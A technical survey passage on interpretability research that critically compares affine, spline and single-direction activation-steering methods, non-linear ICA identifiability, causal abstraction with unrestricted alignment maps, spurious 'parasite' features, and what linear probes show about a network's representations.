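### Why the offset matters

An affine subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space that need not pass through zero. Its points have the form

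s = b + Dz

where b is a fixed vector called the offset, the columns of D are a few perpendicular atoms, and the entries of z can have either sign. Without the offset, it is a linear subspace, which always contains zero.

Suppose three animals have the activations (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1), while activations for unrelated text average (0, 0). PCA subtracts the animals' mean, (4, 0), and gives (0, 1) as the direction in which they vary. With the mean as the offset, the subspace consists of the points (4, z) and contains all three animals. If the offset is left out, the subspace consists of the points (0, z), which are all at least 4 away from every animal. Difference-in-means gives the direction (1, 0) instead. The line through zero in that direction contains the middle animal, but also (−4, 0), on the opposite side of zero.

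All five affine methods in the benchmark use the mean of the concept's activations as the offset, but they choose D differently. PCA and factor analysis use only the variation in the activations. Two kinds of linear probe learn to distinguish the concept's values, and the main directions of their weights become the atoms. A version of difference-in-means compares the average activations of every pair of values.

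The table gives final scores averaged over the concepts. The single directions come from ordinary difference-in-means and ReFT-r1.

| Method | Gemma (1B) | Gemma (27B) | Llama (8B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine methods | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE directions | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single directions | 0.68–1.04 | 1.02–1.14 | 0.78–1.10 | 0.60–0.74 |
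| Random points around the centroid | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine methods score higher than single directions on every model, though on Llama the gap is small compared with the variation between concepts. Much of their advantage comes from the offset. When Appapogu and colleagues kept the same atoms but set the offset to zero, scores fell on all four models. On Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered in every direction around the concept's centroid scored almost as well as the affine methods.

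These random points did badly on the other three models. They sharply reduced fluency, to 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen. Gemma-3-27B stayed fairly fluent but seldom mentioned the concept. Steering these models well therefore requires a good choice of atoms as well as a good offset.

Even on Gemma-3-1B, the final score may exaggerate how well the random points did. Because it combines averages, outputs that mention animals but ignore the instruction can compensate for outputs that do the opposite. The researchers also report a score from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark designed for single concepts. This score leaves out diversity, and its values are so much lower that the researchers must have computed it separately for each output. On it, the affine methods reached 1.12–1.22 and the random points 0.84.

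### Handicaps for single directions and SAEs

The benchmark samples positive and negative coefficients around zero for single directions and SAE atoms. Half the points on a single line therefore lie on the side away from the concept, like (−4, 0) in the example. For SAEs, the researchers combined the atoms of up to 16 latents that distinguished the concept from other text. A real SAE code never contains a negative number, but the chance that 16 random coefficients are all non-negative is 1 in 65,536. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether non-negative codes are useful.

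Moving an activation towards a point near zero also removes part of what the layer's activations share. The affine methods avoid this because their offset includes the layer's average activation. Using the average activation of ordinary text as the offset would show how much of the gain comes from locating the concept and how much from staying where activations normally lie. The researchers left other offsets to future work.

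Steering with a single direction usually means adding it to the activation, which avoids this problem. In the example, adding the full difference in means, (4, 0), moves an average unrelated activation to the animals' centroid. Appapogu and colleagues tried adding directions but found that the outputs often collapsed to a few values of the concept. So one direction may be enough to make a model write about animals in general, even if it cannot produce a variety of them. The success of offsets is not evidence against a linear representation of the concept as a whole.

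### Different amounts of information

The affine methods learned from sentences about the target concept, while the mixture and the SAEs learned from general text and used the concept's sentences only to choose a region or latents. The researchers class PCA and factor analysis as unsupervised because they do not use labels for individual values, but both methods still needed a set of sentences about animals. Given those sentences, the labels added almost nothing. On Gemma-3-1B, PCA scored 1.58 and the pairwise version of difference-in-means, which uses the labels, scored 1.59.

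Differences in training data may also explain why a single factor analyser beat the mixture on three of the four models. The benchmark also used only one of the mixture's 9,000 regions for each concept. If animals are spread over several regions, as emotions were in Shafran and colleagues' mixture, one region can't cover them all. This might be why the mixture beat every other steering method on Qwen but did worse than the SAEs on Llama and Gemma-3-27B.

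The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) urges similar caution about a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to answer in different languages. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 out of 100 when applied to activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE codes. According to the survey, this result shows that one complete procedure outperformed the other but doesn't identify the cause, which could be reconstruction error or dictionary quality. The two procedures also intervened in different layers.

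The affine methods also produced instances of concepts that were not in their examples. With factor analysis, the outputs of Gemma-3-1B contained an average of 72 instances of animals that were not in the benchmark's list, compared with 41 for difference-in-means with a single direction and 6 for ReFT-r1. But on Gemma-3-27B, SAEs produced the most new animals, countries, plants and vehicles, so learning from the concept's own sentences does not always help a method produce new instances.

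### A curve through the weekdays

The only curved shape in the benchmark is a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic polynomial pieces that have the same slope and curvature where they meet. The method comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They reduce the activations to 64 principal components, average them for each day to get seven centroids, and fit a closed spline through the centroids in order. If Monday is position 0, position 2.5 is halfway along the piece from Wednesday to Thursday.

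Following the curve keeps an activation at a normal distance from the centre. If the days lay on a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" Along the curve, the model's probabilities shifted steadily from one day to the next. Along straight lines, they jumped between days that are not neighbours. The total distance from the model's ordinary pattern of answers was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for straight lines.

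This comparison favours the curve for another reason. When steering along the curve, the researchers changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, but they replaced the whole activation when steering along a straight line. A straight path through the same 64 components would have isolated the effect of curvature.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a straight path and adjusted it until the model's answers moved through the days in their natural way. They then scored how closely the path followed the spline, where 1 means an exact match. The adjusted path scored 0.77 and the straight line 0.42, so a search guided only by the model's answers bent the path towards the spline. However, layer 28 is close to the end of this 32-layer model, where activations and answers are bound to be closely linked.

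In MAxBench, the spline's results on weekdays were mixed:

| Method | Gemma (27B) | Llama (8B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline, all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE directions | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Single directions | 1.33 | 1.15–1.39 | 0.55–0.73 |
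| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

With all seven days, the spline led on Gemma-3-27B, was about level with the best affine method on Qwen and trailed on Llama. But the affine methods were tested with some days missing. Under the same condition, the spline only tied with the best affine method on Gemma-3-27B and did worse on the other two models. Appapogu and colleagues fairly call the spline competitive with the best methods, but its lead on Gemma-3-27B may come from the extra days rather than its shape.

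A flat plane can do well on this test because it contains the whole weekday circle. Engels and colleagues had found that when they moved an activation within such a plane, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. Random points with the same spread in both directions cover all angles evenly, so they can produce all seven days about equally often even when they are not on the circle.

The scoring also ignores the order of the days. Swapping "Tuesday" and "Friday" throughout the outputs would leave the score unchanged. A method therefore cannot score higher by moving smoothly from one day to the next, which is the benefit Wurgaft and colleagues measured. A better test of the curve would check whether a method can steer the output to a particular day, or move it two days forward.

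Curves have been tested little on other concepts. The spline needs ordered values, and animals and countries have no natural order. In its standard form, it also needs the complete sequence, so Appapogu and colleagues did not use it even for years, which do have an order.

### Steering as a measure of an explanation

Prompting beat every steering method on the three larger models when averaged over the concepts. The researchers told the model to talk about the concept and gave it three example answers. Prompting did badly on Gemma-3-1B, which often failed to mention the concept when told to. Among the weekday results in the table, only the spline on Gemma-3-27B scored higher than prompting. Wu and colleagues had also found prompting better than existing steering methods for single concepts. These results favor prompting for controlling a model, but a prompt does not show where the model represents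 the concept.

A high steering score does not establish that a concept has a simple shape, either. As a control, Appapogu and colleagues applied the methods to unrelated nouns such as "door", "king" and "bread". These should need many dimensions, so their scores should be low and rise as the number of atoms grows. The scores followed this pattern on Gemma-3-1B and Llama, but on Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen, some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns. Either the methods failed to find those concepts' structure or the shapes they assume do not fit those concepts.

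Steering also tests only one use of an explanation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting a concept with directions for changing it. They tried a range of directions between the difference in means and a version of it that corrects for variation within each class, and compared steering effects at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was.

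The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both coordinates. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the noise, so the direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the direction for steering is (1, 0). A benchmark that only tests steering would therefore reject (1, −1), even though it is the better detector.

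## What unrestricted non-linear maps can find in any network

Quadratic latents, mixtures of regions and splines each allow only certain kinds of curve. A map without such limits can be flexible enough to create the structure that researchers then attribute to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm, and in experiments they matched networks with random weights to an algorithm. Statisticians met a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s.

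### Independent components that are not unique

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are weighted sums of independent sources. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that normally distributed sources can be recovered only up to a rotation, and that sources with other distributions remove this ambiguity. Non-linear ICA replaces the weighted sum with x = g(s), where g can be any invertible function of the sources s. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that this problem always has infinitely many solutions if g is unrestricted.

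One of their constructions starts with two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, which are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on the distance from zero, r = √(s₁² + s₂²). Now rotate every point around zero by an angle of 90° × r:

| Sources (s₁, s₂) | Distance r | Rotation | New code (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 90° | (−1, 0) |
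| (2, 0) | 2 | 180° | (−2, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 270° | (0, −3) |

Each ring of points turns as a whole, so the density stays the same everywhere. The new coordinates y₁ and y₂ are therefore also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. But y₁ equals −s₂ at distance 1, −s₁ at distance 2 and s₂ at distance 3, so it has no fixed meaning. Because the rotation does not change r, a decoder can turn each point back and then apply g, which reconstructs every activation perfectly. We therefore cannot detect that the code is wrong by checking the reconstruction error or the independence of the coordinates.

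Non-normal sources can be identified if the map is linear, but not if it can be any non-linear function. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes how to convert each source to a normal distribution, rotate, and convert back, which gives different sources that are still independent. According to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), one can also construct a function of any two variables x₁ and x₂ that is independent of x₁. If they are continuous, the percentile of x₂ among all points with the same x₁ is such a function, because it is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever x₁ is. If independence were the only requirement, any single neuron could therefore count as an independent component.

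*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits the 1999 paper with prompting the search for extra assumptions that make the answer unique. One option is an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, that changes the distribution of the sources. Suppose s₁ has variance 1 under label A and 4 under label B, while s₂ always has variance 1. Under label B, the density now differs between directions, and the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Requiring independence within each label therefore rules out this wrong code. (General proofs need more varied changes than two labels provide.)

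Changes over time can play the same role. Later methods that use temporal structure provably recover the components, as Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restricts the form of g instead, and the uniqueness theorem for sparse autoencoders relies on sparsity and a linear decoder. For a language model, the preceding token or the topic of the text might serve as an auxiliary variable. But proofs that use such a variable also assume that the sources are independent once it is known, and concepts may not be.

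### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task psychologists have given to infants and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, p for whether the objects in the first pair match and q for whether those in the second do, then checks whether p equals q.

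Suppose the base input is (circle, circle, star, star). Both p and q are true, so the answer is yes. For the source input (circle, square, star, star), p is false. Copying this value of p into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to no. If the network uses the same algorithm, copying the part of its activation that represents p from the source run into the base run should also change its answer to no. This copying is called an interchange intervention.

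To carry it out, researchers need to find p in the network. An alignment map φ converts an activation x into a code z = φ(x) with the same number of coordinates, and its inverse φ⁻¹ reverses this. The researchers assign some coordinates to p, copy them from the source's code to the base's code, apply φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), used earlier as a baseline for mixtures, trains φ so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out swaps on which the two answers match.

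If φ is an orthogonal matrix, then x = Dz, where the atoms are perpendicular and the code is signed. PCA has the same form, but here training selects the atoms for their effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation revealed this algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task, while no grouping of single neurons did. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows φ to be non-linear.

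### Any algorithm that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if φ can be any invertible function, there is always one that gives perfect agreement. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
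4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is plausible for transformers because the researchers also proved that, ignoring rounding, it holds with probability 1 for random initial weights.

The proof builds a map that works like a look-up table. Suppose one input has the code (1, 1) and another has (2, 2), so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. Copying the first coordinate from the second input to the first gives (2, 1), which no input produces. The inverse map can therefore send (2, 1) to any unused activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer for this swap. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the chosen activation into an output.

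Every algorithm that solves the task and fits into the network therefore passes the test. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar problem in philosophy, the "triviality arguments" by Putnam and Searle against theories in which a physical system can count as performing a computation with few limits on how its states map to the computation's.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss information that the network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map succeeds no matter what the network does. They know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

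### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using maps made from reversible neural networks. Their first model had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the pairs task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the scores for the algorithm with p and q dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the variables became hard to access. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. Non-linear maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing.

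The non-linear maps could not learn every alignment, however. Every kind of map scored near 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object itself. A non-linear map could memorise a training set of 1,000 interventions, scoring over 99% on it, but it scored no more than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million.

The next task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Of the four Pythia language models tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps still reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

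The most direct evidence comes from a logic task for which Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use a known formula. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same output but have different intermediate variables, and the network was trained to hold the first formula's variables in its second layer. With a linear map, the first formula scored almost perfectly and the second about 75%. With a non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared.

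### Restricting the map or charging for its length

The logic task supports the simplest reply, restricting the class of maps. Linear maps identified the right formula, and the non-linear methods in the preceding sections are also quite restricted. But the restriction is itself an assumption about how the network stores information, so a good score can't independently confirm that assumption. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps rose and fell roughly with the model's own performance, which suggests that the scores measure something real. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally.

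Another reply is to penalize description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the map plus the number needed to correct its errors. For a layer of 16 neurons, an orthogonal matrix has 120 free parameters, which take 3,840 bits at 32 bits each. A look-up table that stores the yes-or-no answers to 1.28 million interventions could take 1.28 million bits, so the penalty rules it out.

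An alignment map φ can be compact and still solve the task itself. For example, a short program can check whether two objects are identical, so φ could contain that program while the network contributes nothing. A better test would compare φ with the shortest map that performs the task from the raw inputs. If φ is much shorter, the network must be performing part of the computation.

The Pythia results suggest that complexity is informative in this relative sense. The 410-million-parameter model needed a map with several layers early in training, but one or two layers were enough later, and a linear map was nearly enough by the end. Reporting accuracy for maps of increasing size would show this change, which a single score for the largest map would hide. Sutter and colleagues did not test a description-length penalty. They note that researchers had proposed such penalties and memorisation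 controls for probes without settling how complex a probe should be.

### New inputs and untrained networks

A look-up table fails on inputs it does not contain, so a map should also have to work on new inputs. Whether it does can depend heavily on how new they are. In the main Pythia experiment, the new test sentences could contain names from the training sentences, and the maps succeeded even on random models. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model but was still perfect on the trained one. The linear map also did fairly well on the trained model.

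This is the most encouraging result for non-linear maps, but it comes from one model and one task. In the pairs task, the maps scored over 80% on random networks even though the test inputs were freshly drawn random vectors. A map that learns to compare objects will also work on new ones. Researchers therefore need to withhold whatever the map might have learned to process by itself, which can be hard to identify in advance.

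Random networks are a useful baseline because they contain information about the input but no learned algorithm. If a map scores 100% on both the trained and the random network, we can't learn anything about training from its score. But a lower score on the random network does not show which algorithm the trained one uses. In the logic task, for example, the non-linear map matched a trained network to both formulas. The random network can also score higher than the trained one. The two smallest Pythia models aligned perfectly before training but less well afterwards, perhaps because their activations had become so alike that the map could no longer extract the input.

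### When successful interventions count

Intervening on the network tests what it does with an activation, but doing so does not settle the question, because the theorem is about interventions and the random models passed an intervention test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network a variable is represented.

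A successful intervention is weaker evidence when the map was trained on the same kind of intervention. DAS adjusts φ until the swaps work, so a flexible φ can learn to produce the required outputs. Semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders learn their atoms from activations alone, so correctly predicting the effect of steering with an atom provides new evidence, unless the researchers tried many atoms and reported only the best.

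### Spurious features in linear maps

Restricting maps to linear ones stops them from storing arbitrary tables but does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and one for grammatical number. The network doesn't use the first coordinate, and predicts "is" if the second is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man" has the activation (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5). An alignment map rotates the plane by 45°, so its code consists of the sum and difference of the two coordinates, each divided by √2. Copying the sum from "the woman" to "the man" gives the activation (0, 0.5), and the network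 now predicts "are". This makes gender appear to determine the verb, although the network doesn't use it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B.

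Their second case was the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a feature that the MIB benchmark had proposed as plausible. Inserting "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The map produced this change in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations alone had failed. But when the researchers removed the two directions it had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. This gives little reason to think that the model normally uses these directions to add, although it may have compensated for their removal.

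Another warning sign was that the direction separating sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions could coincide. A large angle doesn't prove that a concept is spurious, though, because the best directions for detecting and steering a real concept can also differ.

### What a linear probe shows

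*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that an accurate linear probe is weaker evidence that a network represents a property linearly than researchers often assume. The probe predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and a weighted sum of enough random curved functions can approximate almost any smooth function. The network's random features can therefore supply the non-linearity that the probe lacks.

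They demonstrated this with networks that received a non-linear transformation of two hidden numbers. With random weights and about 100 features, a linear probe already recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Forward accuracy could not distinguish this network from a trained one, so the researchers proposed three further tests:

- **Reverse predictivity.** How much of the activations' variance can one predict linearly from the properties?
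- **Spectral concentration.** Do the properties account for the directions in which activations vary most?
- **Transfer.** Does a probe trained under one condition work under another?

In a simple example of the first test, an activation has ten independent coordinates of equal variance, one of which is the property. A probe can predict the property perfectly from the activation, but the property predicts only 10% of the activation's variance. No single property could predict more, so the researchers also divide this share by the largest share that any set of properties of the same size could predict. In their simulation with 1,024 features, the reverse score was about 0.2 with random weights and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights. Training without the penalty gave 0.78, although the probe was equally accurate.

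They then applied the tests to DINOv3, a vision transformer, using artificial scenes with 12 known object positions. The table compares the trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture.

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the positions' variance that a probe explains | 0.88 | 0.33–0.66 |
| Share of the activations' variance that the positions explain | 0.18 | 0.02 |
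| Correlation between probe and true position, same drawing style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same, after a change of drawing style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The range in the first row comes from different probe settings. The first two rows use the transformer's summary vector, and the last two use an average over patches. Training clearly added structure, but the positions explained far less of the activations than in the simulated network trained with the penalty. On two of three simpler image collections, the trained network had lower reverse predictivity than the random one, although its probes were more accurate.

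A successful probe proves that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but not that the network learned to arrange its activations around the property or uses it to produce the output. An unsuccessful probe also proves little, because superposition can prevent it from detecting a linearly stored feature.

The additional tests are much stricter than the linear representation hypothesis requires. A general-purpose network has to represent much more than a dozen positions. A concept with its own direction that appears in one text in a thousand would explain almost none of the variance, and a concept represented on a circle would also score low on tests based on straight lines. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that transfer tests or sparse autoencoders are better for detecting rare or superposed features.
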